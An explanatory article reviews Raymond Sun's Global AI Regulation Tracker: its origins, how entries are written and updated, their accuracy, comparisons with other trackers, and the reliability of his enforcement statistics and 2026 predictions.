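# Raymond Sun's Global AI Regulation Tracker

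## What is the Global AI Regulation Tracker, and what does it cover?

The Global AI Regulation Tracker is a free website built around a world map of artificial intelligence rules. Clicking a country opens a one-page summary of its AI laws, bills, policies and official statements, with links to the sources. Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer and programmer in Sydney who publishes online as "techieray", launched the site in May 2023 and maintains it himself in his spare time.

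Such a map is useful because AI rules take many forms. Some countries have passed rules specifically about AI, but even these have little in common. *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson's February 2026 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes three recent examples. South Korea's AI Framework Act strengthens transparency and safety requirements. Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly encourages companies to cooperate, though it lets the government publish the names of those that use AI to violate human rights. China's labelling rules generally require service providers to mark AI-generated content.

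Other rules come from laws written without AI in mind. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and fined its maker, OpenAI, 15 million euros in December 2024, both times under older privacy law, as Sun recounts in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (2026). The fine was overturned on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. India added its labelling duties for synthetic media to existing rules for internet intermediaries. Australia has no general AI statute. *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists what applies instead: technology-neutral laws, sector regulation, online-safety instruments, public-sector policy and voluntary guidance.

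A company that wants to know whether its app is legal in Australia therefore has to check several sources, then start again for the next country, perhaps in a language none of its staff can read. Ria, a software engineer in Chile who built a similar map, estimates that there are hundreds of sources for a researcher to check.

### From LinkedIn posts to a website

Sun ran into this problem at work. He finished a law degree at the University of Technology Sydney in 2019, where he also took computer science electives, and joined the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, now HSF Kramer, in 2020 (UTS, 2023). As a student, he worked at LawPath, a legal technology start-up, and helped build its document automation platform, he told the Law Society Journal. According to HSF Kramer, his work since then has included examining code in a software licence dispute and checking an electric vehicle's operating-system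 code against export controls. When Sun listed the tracker on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, he wrote that clients kept asking him "what's the law in X country".

The history of the tracker comes almost entirely from Sun's March 2025 essay, *Solo to Global*. He had kept a private notebook on how different countries draft AI rules, and in 2020 he began posting from it on LinkedIn, where it drew modest attention. His audience grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and he decided to gather the posts on one website that readers could search by country. He built it over a weekend as a new page on his personal site and launched it on 23 May 2023.

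Sun found every existing AI regulation tracker hard to use, full of legal language, badly out of date or behind a paywall. He named none of them, so the complaint is hard to test, although the web page of one prominent alternative, the IAPP's, now carries a "member" label. In response, he adopted what he called the one-click rule, under which a reader should reach anything on his site in a single click, with no login, elaborate menus or side pages.

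The rule has held better for the map than for the features added around it. Sun promises that browsing will always be free, but the site now has a "Sign in" button for account holders, and a free account is limited to three AI-assisted searches a day.

The tracker is also separate from the one his employer, HSF Kramer, runs. The firm launched its tracker in May 2025 (Sareen, 2025, *HSF Launches Free Tool To Track AI Regulatory Changes*), two years after Sun launched his, and credits it to its emerging technology group.

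### What counts as covered

The map began with profiles of only nine major jurisdictions, all of which Sun already knew well: the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore and Australia. (A jurisdiction is any territory or body with its own rules, so the EU and individual US states both count.) He worked on the rest of the world on weekends, with a stated goal of one new country a week, and in February 2025 he announced that the map was complete, with "all 195+ countries" on it. The expansion took about ninety weeks, so he added roughly two countries a week while working full-time, which suggests that many of the later profiles started out short.

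Sun wrote that by February 2025 every corner of the globe had "at least some profile or news update" about AI policy or regulation. A single news item can therefore be enough for a place to count as covered, so its presence on the map does not mean it has an AI law.

Sun added the 50 US states in 2026, prompted by the country's 250th anniversary. Clicking on a state now brings up both the federal profile and the state's own. In *Tracking all 50 US states*, Sun compares the work to building a second tracker and gives a good reason for it: much of the law that binds companies in the United States is state law, on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, chatbot disclosure, deepfakes and children's safety. Previously, a reader who clicked on the United States could easily have mistaken the federal profile for a full account of the country's AI regulation.

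*Global AI Regulation Tracker now has a MCP server*, Sun's announcement of a service that lets AI assistants query the data, gives the current total as "200+ jurisdictions, including all US states". That is a loose minimum, since 195 countries and 50 states already make 245. *A data science approach to tracking AI regulation*, Sun's guide for programmers, suggests a still larger number. In December 2025, before the states were added, it listed codes for about 245 countries and territories, plus twelve groups such as the G7, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The list includes places such as Antarctica and the Pitcairn Islands, but it doesn't show how much information the database holds on each.

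### Inside a country profile

Clicking a place on the map opens its country profile, which holds a short summary in bullet points, Sun's commentary where he has written some, and a collection of entries. An entry is one item in the tracker's database, normally with a date. It consists mainly of a summary in Sun's words and a link to the source, according to the documentation for his programming library, *techieray_ai_reg_tracker-api*.

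Sun sorts the entries under up to seven headings, and not every country has all of them. Three are for news:

- Latest Developments
- Sector Developments
- Bilateral & Multilateral Developments

The other four are for documents:

- Official Materials
- Acts, Bills & Reforms
- Guidelines, Frameworks & Standards
- Executive & Regulatory Instruments

The tracker's entries for Australia can relate to the law in very different ways. One of the earliest records the government's eight AI ethics principles from 2019. Sun's summary names all eight, and the entry links to the industry department's page. That page is a primary source, meaning an official document, like a statute, a regulator's notice or a ministry's press release.

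The 2 December 2025 issue of Sun's newsletter, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, which draws on the same database, has two later Australian entries. The first, dated 28 November, covers the National AI Centre's guidance on labelling AI-generated content and describes the guidance as voluntary. The second, dated 1 December, begins "It is reported that" and says the government had decided against a standalone AI law. The official plan was due the next day.

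That second entry fairly described the position in December 2025. It would mislead a reader who relied on it alone a year later, because the government set up an Office of AI in July 2026 to develop and legislate mandatory standards, according to the legal directory Legal 500. A profile is more like a collection of dated entries than a statement of current law, so the reader has to work out which entries are out of date.

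Entries also vary in importance. The *Ctrl+AI+Reg* issue of 1 June 2026 has one entry each for the Spanish cabinet's approval of a draft law on AI governance, a Ghanaian minister's call at a business round table in Accra for urgent policy measures, and an American senator's magazine article in favour of taxing AI companies. A single event can have more than one entry. The same issue lists an agreement on AI security between Australia and the United Kingdom under both Europe and Oceania.

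There is a case for such broad coverage. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of such projects, finds that most of them focus on enacted law, although agency guidance changes quickly and often matters more than statutes. It also finds that voluntary commitments are poorly mapped and that there is little deep analysis of non-Western jurisdictions. In a country with no AI law, a minister's speech may be the only sign of future regulation. The drawback is that readers have to distinguish such signs from actual rules themselves.

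### The other features

Sun has added several tools beside the map. The newsfeed shows raw search results on AI regulation from the previous five days, and he built it as a backup for when his own entries lagged. A newer "Global Updates" tab gathers the past week's entries from all countries. The governance library holds reference material that Sun picks by hand, such as policy templates and risk management frameworks. A separate Chinese-language site serves readers in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, and Sun reported in 2025 that he updated it at the same time as the English one. The tracker also has charts of the data, a "Vibe Meter" that scores each country's enforcement culture, and paid access for software developers.

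The comparison tool uses a language model (GPT-4, when Sun described the tool in 2025) to compare any two countries side by side, based on the tracker's own content. Sun once offered a chatbot that also drew on this content, but he withdrew it in January 2025 because few people used it, it was expensive to run, and its answers were unreliable. The comparisons may also be unreliable because a model has to interpret the entries, so users should check them against the two countries' profiles. Sun has continued to pursue AI features, announcing an AI-enabled search in the 20 May 2026 issue of *Ctrl+AI+Reg*.

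### How it differs from other trackers

Comparing the tracker with three alternatives makes its strengths and weaknesses easier to see. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* covers selected jurisdictions in a long table. Bird & Bird, an international law firm, publishes the *AI Regulatory Horizon Tracker*. A language model does the research for Ria's map, airegulationmap.org, which she announced in August 2026 in a forum post, *AI Regulation Map*, under the username riadeane.

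| Tracker | Coverage | What it offers on each place | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Regulation Tracker | 200+ jurisdictions, including all US states | Entries under up to seven headings, with links | Raymond Sun |
| IAPP | 29 jurisdictions (January 2026) | AI-specific rules, relevant authorities, other laws, wider context | IAPP researchers and outside contributors |
| Bird & Bird | 22 jurisdictions | Answers to legal questions, and a colour-coded overview | The firm's lawyers |
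| Ria's airegulationmap.org | 196 countries | Scores from 1 to 5, with reasons and sources | Claude, an AI model, in monthly runs |

The IAPP's tracker is deliberately narrower. Simpson, Denney and colleagues, who compile it, say it covers a "subset of jurisdictions", and they do not try to include every initiative even within those. The 29 jurisdictions it covers include all nine of Sun's original ones.

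The IAPP's table offers extra depth on Australia. It names seven relevant authorities, marks the Privacy Act, the Copyright Act and others as in force, and explains that organisations must now disclose when they make automated decisions. A newcomer would learn the outline of Australian law faster from this table than from a chronological list of entries. But the table falls out of date between editions. The Australian section of the January 2026 edition opens with the statement that the country "is developing" a national AI plan, although the government had released one some weeks earlier. Sun's tracker had an entry on that plan the day before its release.

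Bird & Bird organises its material by legal question. On its Australian page, for instance, the firm considers whether intellectual property law specifically addresses AI and answers that copyright and patent law currently do not. A lawyer can use such an answer immediately. It also records the absence of a law, which a list of developments seldom does because an absence is not an event. The firm also includes political news, such as the Australian treasurer's June 2025 rejection of union demands for workplace AI rules. However, it has no page for most countries.

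Ria's map is closest to Sun's in breadth but differs most in method. Claude rates each country on five dimensions, including how far binding rules extend and how strictly authorities enforce them. Each score is the average of four narrower ratings, and three of the five dimensions feed an overall "maturity index". Readers can use the scores to rank countries or plot enforcement against written law, which would take further work with Sun's entries.

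A score of 5 stands for the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so a country can drop a point without changing any law because the leaders have moved ahead. Ria, who has no background in policy, calls the scoring unaudited and warns that the model can misread sources or miss them entirely, especially when they are in several languages. Each country has a confidence label, and a low one means little public information was available. Sun's map has the same gaps, but readers have to notice for themselves that a profile holds only an item or two.

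## How are entries written and updated, and how accurate are they?

Sun writes the tracker's entries himself, using software that finds news and drafts summaries. *Solo to Global*, his March 2025 essay, describes the process most fully, though his tools have changed somewhat since then.

### From an hour a day to ten minutes

At first, Sun did everything by hand. He searched for "AI regulation" on Google News, Bing News, LinkedIn and Perplexity, an AI search engine. When he found a development in the news, he looked for the primary source. He then wrote a summary in his own words or, when he felt lazy, had Perplexity write a draft that he checked and adjusted. He found Perplexity's summaries more accurate than those of Bing Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but he doesn't describe any test.

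Publishing an entry was awkward because the tracker was a static page with all its text written into its code. For each update, Sun typed the summary and link into the code and uploaded the whole site again. The full routine took him about an hour a night, and each country he added was another place to search.

Sun sped up the updating process in three stages. First, he wrote a Python program that queries news services for each country he covers. After trial and error, he got it to favour official documents over news articles and blogs, and it now finds three to five good updates on command. He says this halved his time, though he may mean only his search time. Next, he moved the content into a cloud database and built an app for adding entries from his phone, which saved about ten more minutes.

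In the last stage, Sun joined these pieces together by extending his program to find, summarise and post updates without him. It was extremely fast, but he was not comfortable with updates appearing on the tracker before he had reviewed them. He settled on a private app that fetches the news and shows him an AI-generated summary, which he consults while writing his own. He later added automatic translation of foreign-language sources and a search for other reports of the same event. By March 2025, the routine took him about ten minutes on average.

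If Sun posts three to five updates in ten minutes, he has two or three minutes to read each source, check the draft and write his own version. That is enough time for a press release but not for a bill. The ten minutes may not include all his reading, because he also says he sets aside midnight to 1 a.m. on weekdays to read and post updates. Even so, a new entry is better understood as a lawyer's quick note that something has happened than as legal analysis.

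### Why Sun kept writing by hand

Sun gives three reasons for not fully automating the tracker. He felt more responsible reviewing each update before it went online. He also saw a copyright advantage in drafting the text himself rather than using raw AI output. The "bigger reason", he writes, is that he remembers what he types far better than what he only reads, and he built the tracker primarily as his own notebook.

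This last reason gives him a personal motive to read his sources with some care, which a publisher buying summaries in bulk might lack. But quality control that depends on how he likes to learn is fragile. If he came to prefer reading machine-written entries, no colleague or published editorial rule would stop him from switching to them.

In 2025, Sun refused to let software post even a short news summary without his review. He seems to have handed more of the work to software since then. By April 2026, he was posting updates every morning and night, and he said that new "agentic" tools, AI programs that carry out several steps on their own, had made the routine easier. He didn't say which steps they had taken over. In June 2026, he introduced an essay on enforcement that he said rewrites itself whenever a new entry is added to the database.

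### How often the tracker changes

Sun says the tracker is updated daily. Since late May 2026, readers have been able to follow new entries in the free "Global Updates" tab, which Sun introduced in an announcement that the newsletter directory Reletter reproduces in part. Entries stay in the tab for a week, after which readers have to look for them in the country profiles.

The tab took over the role of news digest from the newsletter, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. Reletter counted 341 issues by mid-June 2026 and gave the newsletter's age as two years, or roughly three issues a week. In the issue of 1 June 2026, Sun announced that the newsletter would become a weekly wrap of updates, with "big picture" analysis for paying subscribers, and a monthly essay. He also started a series called "Visualised" on 12 June.

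The weekly wrap has kept to its schedule better than the essay has. At least fifteen wraps came out between 1 June and 18 August, three to seven days apart. The first essay appeared on 3 June, and an updated version followed on 20 July. Sun said in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (2026) that subscribers would receive a revised version of the same essay every month. No August version had appeared by 18 August, when that day's wrap still directed readers to July's. The new schedule therefore held for at least eleven weeks, but it is uncertain whether it lasted into the autumn.

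On 1 June, non-paying readers of the wrap could see the entries but not the analysis. By the 12 July issue, the analysis came first and the free preview ended before the entries began, so non-paying readers now need the tab to see the entries.

Even with daily updates, most profiles on the map of more than 200 jurisdictions probably go weeks without a new entry. Most wraps open with a list of the places they cover. The list names fourteen places on 12 July, nine on 29 July, eight on 5 August, seven on 12 August and six on 18 August. The United States, China, South Korea and Australia are on all five lists. Nigeria is the only African country on any of them, and no Latin American country appears. Sun may have left some entries out of the newsletter, since he refers readers to the tab for "fuller updates". When a profile has no new entry, a reader cannot tell whether nothing happened there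 or Sun's searches missed it.

### What is known about accuracy

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate the tracker is. When Sun described his workflow, he mentioned no independent audit, correction log or error rate, and no one appears to have published any since.

In early 2025, Sun began a trial of an API, an interface that lets other programs request data from the tracker. He wrote in *API to Global AI Regulation Tracker now available* (2025) that developers used it at their own risk and that he was still cleaning up and completing the data. The trial covered only the three news headings, which may mean the four headings for laws and other documents needed more work. The same month, he said he might release the whole dataset once he was comfortable it was "clean, complete and reliable".

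Sun sounded more confident in August 2026, when he announced the service that connects the tracker to AI assistants and said they could now answer questions about AI regulation "with better accuracy". The assistants may well do better with the tracker than without it, but his claim doesn't show that the entries are right, and an assistant that relies on a mistaken entry will repeat the mistake.

The table gives seven examples of developments reported in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, from the issues of 6 May 2025, 5 December 2025 and 1 June 2026. The last column is inferred from the wording of each entry.

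| Development | Date on the entry | Date of the issue | Days between | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's extra AI budget | 2 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 4 | Science ministry |
| No clear timeline for a Malaysian AI law | 3 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 3 | Press report of a minister's remarks |
| US AI Civil Rights Act reintroduced | 2 December 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 3 | The bill's sponsors |
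| Canada's accessible-AI standard | 3 December 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 2 | Accessibility Standards Canada |
| Spain's draft law on AI governance | 26 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 6 | Spanish government |
| New name for the NIST AI consortium | 29 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 3 | NIST, the US standards institute |
| UK–Australia memorandum on AI security | 25 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 7 | The two governments |

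The 24 entries that non-paying readers can see in these three issues all appeared within a week of the date Sun gives. Delays are probably shorter on the tracker itself, where Sun posts every day.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Comparing headlines with summaries, and entries with each other, can expose inconsistencies, but only the official document can confirm a figure or a date. Even checking all seven cases against official documents would not give an error rate for the tracker, because the cases are few and hand-picked.

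The two entries on the UK–Australia memorandum give the same date and main fact, but only the British one mentions that the agreement is between the two countries' AI safety and security institutes. The entry on the AI Civil Rights Act is the most useful of the set because Sun describes the bill's three main provisions and explains that an earlier version stalled in the previous Congress and expired, so readers can see that reintroduction doesn't guarantee passage.

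Other entries are less precise or less complete. The headline on South Korea says the country secured $1.33 billion "to boost AI computing power", but according to the summary, 76%, about $1 billion, is for buying processors, and the rest supports language models and Korean-made AI chips. In the Canadian entry, Sun writes that the standard "mandates" accessible education and training, but he doesn't say whether any organisation has to follow it, which is the main question for a company deciding what to do. The Spanish entry correctly labels the law a draft but leaves out what it would require and what must happen before it takes effect.

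The clearest mismatch is in an Indonesian entry from the 1 June issue. In the headline, the country's competition authority "announces Digital Market Law", but according to the summary it has only argued for creating such a law. Someone skimming the headlines would think Indonesia had a new law, or at least a finished text.

The entries also became much shorter. The Canadian summary of December 2025 has four sentences and about 110 words, while all seventeen summaries in the June 2026 issue are one sentence long. One sentence seldom has room for a law's legal status, scope and start date. Sun may keep longer versions on the tracker, since the announcement of the "Global Updates" tab promised "full descriptions".

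### Where errors can enter

To guard against missing mistakes in an AI draft, Sun writes his own summary and uses the draft only as a reference. He also withdrew the tracker's chatbot, partly because its output was unreliable. But the June 2026 entries suggest that he now edits less heavily than he described in 2025. The Indonesian summary includes "AI (AI)", which looks as if a program replaced "artificial intelligence" with its abbreviation. The summary of an Australian agency's guidance uses the American spelling "recognizing", although Sun's entries six months earlier used "emphasises" and "organisations". These details don't prove that a machine wrote the sentences, since he could have carried the spelling over from a source.

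Translation can also change a source's meaning. Sun's app translates foreign-language sources automatically, and Sun can compare the translations with other reports of the same event. He writes Chinese well enough to maintain the tracker's Chinese edition, so he is better placed to catch errors in translations from Chinese than from Korean or Indonesian.

A South Korean entry in the June issue shows how such an error could go unnoticed. It calls a government plan the "Private Information Protection Promotion Plan for Responding to AI-Based Cyber Threats". An English-speaking lawyer would take "private information protection" to mean privacy law, but the plan more likely concerns information security in the private sector. The rest of the entry is about cyber attacks and cooperation between government and business, and the Korean term for "information protection" is also the usual term for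 information security.

Sun often relies on press reports, which are a weaker basis than official documents. Eight of the 24 entries begin with "It is reported that", which appears to be his signal for a secondary source. The phrase is a useful warning, but it omits who reported the news and how they knew. One such entry, on British copyright policy, relies on an unnamed source close to a minister. Sun does better in the issue of 29 June 2026, where he names the broadcaster ABC as his source for an Australian senator's allegation of a secret copyright deal and includes the minister's dismissal of it.

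As further safeguards, his program favors official sources and searches for corroborating reports. Corroboration is of limited help because news outlets often repeat one another, so five articles can all derive from one mistaken report. Official sources can also be biased. A ministry's press release is good evidence of what the ministry announced, but it may present the policy too favorably. The headline on Canada's standard calls it the "world's first", while Sun's summary says only that it "is described as" the first, without saying by whom.

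The last risk is that one person makes all the decisions. Sun works on the tracker around a full-time job, often after midnight, and doesn't mention a second reader. Small slips get through. In the issues of 7 July and 18 August 2026, for example, the promised "Opinion on ." is missing its topic. However, a single editor can be more consistent than a team, and Sun is a practising technology lawyer who follows the subject daily. Readers can also send him updates through an online form, which partly makes up for the lack of colleagues. The form works best for countries whose experts already use the tracker, which are unlikely to be the countries with the thinnest profiles.

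### If Sun stops

The same dependence makes the tracker's future uncertain. Sun wrote in 2025 that he would continue "for as long as possible" and would arrange for the project to carry on if he moved on, but he named no successor or organisation and gave no other details. His time would be much harder to replace than the tracker's funding, since he described the costs as mostly server and API fees, which modest advertising income could cover.

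Releasing the dataset would be the most practical protection, because others could then maintain a copy without Sun. In March 2025, he said this was possible and suggested he might release it in pieces. Without a release or a successor, a long illness or a more demanding job could stop the updates within a day. The map might stay online for months afterwards, and visitors to a rarely updated profile would have little reason to suspect that updates had stopped.

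## What can be concluded from the tracker's counts?

In his essay *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, published on 3 June 2026 and revised on 20 July, Sun also uses statistics from the tracker's entries to describe how governments around the world enforce AI rules. He writes that its patterns "move with the data" because the essay is meant to update automatically with each new entry. The counts below come from the first five patterns, which are free to read. The averages come from dividing his June figures.

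| Field | Entries | Jurisdictions | Entries per jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, data protection and cybersecurity | 1,825 | 133 | 13.7 |
| Copyright | about 240 | not given | – |
| Competition | 176 | 32 | 5.5 |
| Chips and data centres | 78 | 18 | 4.3 |

The July revision barely changed these numbers. Sun revised the largest figure to "more than 1,825" and raised the count for chips and data centres to 79. He also added examples to the section on competition, including a European Commission order of June 2026 that Meta restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business interface. But the competition count stayed at 176 entries in 32 jurisdictions. The added examples may already have been in the June total, or they may have other tags (the labels that assign entries to topics). If neither is true, the total does not update automatically.

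### From most entries to most active enforcers

Sun's heading for the first pattern in June was "Privacy regulators are the most active AI enforcers", and the main number beneath it was the 1,825 entries. The number doesn't support the heading, because most kinds of entry have nothing to do with enforcement. The 1 June 2026 issue of *Ctrl+AI+Reg* has seventeen entries, and none records an adopted law or a penalty. They include a letter from 39 attorneys general opposing a bill, the appointment of a manager at Australia's AI Safety Institute, and a remark by the governor of the Bank of England about British banks' access to an AI model. One week is weak evidence of the proportions in the whole database, but it shows that the total can grow without any regulator taking enforcement action.

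Sun's own account of competition law supports this. He places authorities on a scale from light monitoring to active enforcement, and finds more of them at market studies and inquiries than at any other point. None of those studies or inquiries had produced a remedy when he wrote. If many of the 176 competition entries concern studies, there is no reason to read the privacy entries as enforcement either.

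The largest figure also combines three fields that, as Sun notes, operate independently of one another. The biggest of the three must still have at least a third of the total, or 609 entries, which is more than twice the number for copyright. But that field could be cybersecurity, where much of the activity is guidance and warnings from security agencies, so the total doesn't show that privacy regulators lead.

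The cases Sun names are better evidence than the total. Besides Italy's action against OpenAI, he cites Brazil's suspension of Meta's use of personal data to train models in July 2024 and the Dutch fine on the facial-recognition company Clearview AI that September. In July he added a finding by Canada's privacy commissioner that X and xAI had broken privacy law, and an Italian fine on the chatbot company Character.AI. These cases show that privacy regulators enforce the law against AI companies, but not that they do so more than other regulators. The scandal over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok in January 2026 is a reason for some caution about that comparison, because Sun's April 2026 anniversary post lists responses from communications regulators, privacy authorities, consumer protection bodies, an online safety regulator and French prosecutors.

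A proper ranking would count final orders, bans and fines by type of authority, and leave out those that courts overturned, such as Italy's fine on OpenAI. In July, Sun changed the heading to "Privacy, data protection and cyber dominate the enforcement scene", which matches the three fields in the total but still treats entries as enforcement.

A similar problem arose in the American debate over state AI laws, where a figure of 1,000 bills circulated. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) compared it with an IAPP list of 56 bills, six of which had passed. The list included only bills that apply generally and only to private organisations. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper that proposes a taxonomy of AI rules, warns that using the term "AI regulation" loosely may lead people to believe they are better protected than they are. The taxonomy classifies rules by features such as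 whether they intervene before or after the event and how authorities enforce them.

Sun's database could support part of such a breakdown. According to his guide for programmers, users can request documents separately from news. But "Acts, Bills & Reforms" is a single category, so a count of it would still mix laws in force with proposals that may never pass.

### How one event becomes two entries

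The 1 June newsletter has two entries for the UK–Australia memorandum of 25 May 2026, one under each country. The database stores entries by "market", Sun's term for a country, territory or group, and a reader who clicks on either country on the map should find the agreement there. But adding up the entries counts each country that joined an agreement, so the total overstates the number of agreements. An agreement among five countries, filed the same way, would add five entries.

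It is hard to tell how often this happens. The newsletter usually lists joint events once. The 7 May issue does so for a meeting between the EU and Japan, and the 22 June issue for four two-country events, all under a "Global" heading. The 26 June issue has a single item, with five flags, for a statement by the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of those countries' profiles may still have its own entry for the statement.

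Double counting probably inflates some topics more than others. Governments sign joint statements on security far more readily than on copyright, which Sun says courts are mostly settling. Cybersecurity is part of his largest total, so repeated entries are likely to widen that total's lead over copyright.

Other databases split events too. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital policy in more than 50 jurisdictions, has at least two records of the Colorado legislature passing one bill on 12 May 2026. One covers the bill's consumer rights, and another covers its design requirements. Each record's title names the part it covers, so a researcher can easily merge them. Sun publishes no comparable rule for deciding what counts as one entry.

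### Did deepfake rules peak in 2024?

Sun writes that measures on deepfakes peaked in 2024 and declined in 2025, while the overall volume of AI rules kept growing. He concludes that countries have largely settled on their rules for synthetic media and that regulators are turning to other subjects, especially AI agents. He gives no yearly figures.

Sun seems to use "measure" for any entry in the tracker, not just for rules. He counts "fewer than 180" entries on competition in one place and 176 measures in another. The deepfake trend may therefore reflect news and proposals as well as laws.

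Sun warns that the figure for 2026 covers only part of the year. The essay was published on 3 June, so it covers about five months, and a 2026 count at 42% of the 2025 total would mean the pace hadn't changed. A fair comparison would set January to May 2026 against the same months of earlier years. Sun nevertheless finds the figure "consistent with a plateau". That fits poorly with his April post, where he called the Grok scandal the year's biggest "regulatory accelerant". Both could be true if investigations surged while new laws slowed, but a single count of measures can't separate the two trends.

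Some of the rise to 2024 may only reflect wider coverage, because Sun was still adding countries until February 2025. The fall in 2025 is harder to explain this way, since a fuller map should produce more entries, but coverage could still have contributed. When Sun wrote a new profile, he presumably looked up the country's recent laws, which would have added entries dated 2023 and 2024. These additions would have stopped once the map was complete. Entering an old US state law in 2026 can also raise the total for an earlier year. Sun's July revision names seven states with rules on political deepfakes, but his paragraph on the trend is unchanged from June.

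There is also good reason to believe the peak is real, because many countries held national elections in 2024 and election deepfakes are one of the two areas where Sun finds activity concentrated.

To settle the question, Sun could publish yearly counts for a fixed group of jurisdictions, such as the nine the tracker has covered since 2023. He would count each law once, in the year it was adopted, and give the date he added it to the database. If the count for those nine also peaked in 2024, the slowdown would probably be real, at least for them. If only the worldwide total peaked that year, changes in coverage would be the more likely explanation.

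Digital Policy Alert already has some of what this requires. It draws on official sources, reviews each record in two steps and follows policies from draft to adoption and removal. Dates need this kind of checking. In Sun's 26 June issue, an entry dated 23 June 2026 reports that Brazil's competition authority has begun reviewing a Microsoft deal, but lists the review deadline as December 2023. If this is an old story that resurfaced, a chart based on entry dates would put it in the wrong year.

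### Three legal statements checked

Official texts show that some of the essay's legal statements are wrong or out of date. Sun writes that Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has governed federal departments' automated decisions since 2023. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and required compliance by 1 April 2020, according to the official text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Sun's date probably comes from later amendments, which took effect on 25 April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

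The directive is also an awkward example of how rules on automated decisions are growing out of privacy law, because Canada wrote it specifically for automated decisions.

The essay's account of Colorado was twenty days out of date when it appeared. Sun writes that the start date of the state's AI Act has been pushed to June 2026 and that the federal government has joined a legal challenge to the Act. But the governor had signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. People must be told that such a tool is in use and can ask for a human to review a decision that goes against them. Sun left the passage unchanged on 20 July, after the June start date had passed.

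The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, would have helped Sun's argument. It is narrower than the dedicated AI law it replaced and has roots in privacy law, taking its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from the state's existing privacy act. Sun says something similar is happening worldwide.

The July revision is also out of date on Europe, as it still describes a delay to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as a proposal. Sun's newsletter had reported on 22 June that the European Parliament had approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council had also approved them by 3 July, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) of that date.

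None of these mistakes invalidates the pattern, but they show that the essay doesn't reliably include new developments, even though it is supposed to rewrite itself. A lawyer should therefore check its dates before relying on them.

### The Vibe Meter

Sun's Vibe Meter dashboard scores each country's enforcement culture. He doesn't appear to have published a method for it, so the inputs, scale and weights are unknown.

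The missing method matters because a country can be strict in several ways. It may fine companies often, have severe laws that it seldom uses, or have ministers who threaten action in speeches. Sun says the tracker deliberately follows such "street talk", including speeches and interviews with regulators. In a score based on these entries, tough language could count as much as tough enforcement. Ria publishes the enforcement scale for her map, which runs from rules that exist only on paper to routine audits and published penalties, so readers can see what her scores are meant to measure, even though the scores may be wrong.

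### Four predictions for 2026

At the end of 2025, Sun published *My 4 predictions for AI regulatory culture in 2026*. He had first run Google's Gemini 3 Deep Thinking on the tracker to produce predictions, then used the AI-written article as a reference for his own. He also used AI tools to restyle drafts and verify statements. His article relies on particular laws and his own experience, and it cites no totals from the database. The predictions therefore test Sun's judgement more than the tracker's data. They are also hard to score because they concern attitudes and habits instead of new laws.

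**Sun expected American companies to exploit the conflict between federal and state AI rules.** In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sun expected companies to choose states based on their rules, lawyers to treat some state laws as provisional, and insurers to sell insurance against legal changes. He also thought states might regulate more aggressively, because they would have three to five years to enforce their laws while court cases continued.

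He was right about the conflict. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI Act on 27 April 2026. The legislature replaced the act within weeks, which Holland & Knight (2026) attribute partly to months of legal and political pressure. But Colorado didn't get its years of enforcement. The court order stopped the old law, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new one doesn't apply until January 2027, or later if xAI's lawsuit delays it. The events in Colorado also don't show companies moving between states or buying the new kinds of insurance.

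Sun predicted that European companies would look to Spain for guidance on the AI Act, though he admitted that this "might be a stretch". Spain's AI supervisor had issued practical guides in December 2025, while the official technical standards were running late. Sun expected companies to study these guides because the main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, although he noted that the EU might postpone them.

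The change entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month, and moved the two main deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies lost their most urgent reason to follow Spain's guides, but the wait for official standards also gives the guides more time to spread. Spain's own law on AI governance was still a draft in May. It is not yet clear whether Sun's prediction will come true. Evidence for it would have to show companies or regulators outside Spain using the guides.

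**Sun expected China's amended Cybersecurity Law to make Chinese technology companies more cautious.** From 1 January 2026, the law raised the maximum fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies and 1 million yuan for responsible individuals. Sun visited China twice in 2025 and sensed a more "liability-aware culture". He predicted that compliance officers would gain the power to veto product launches.

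Sun's July revision mentions new rules on data security assessments in June and the removal of 14,000 illegal AI-generated products, announced in July. These show that Chinese regulators were active, but they don't show who makes decisions inside companies, which is what Sun's prediction was about. Surveys of Chinese firms or changes in their launch procedures would be better evidence.

Sun predicted that countries would compete to build AI that reflects their own cultures. He called this the trickiest prediction to write because he couldn't yet identify a specific practical effect, but he suggested that foreign companies might face restrictions if their models didn't reflect local languages, history or values.

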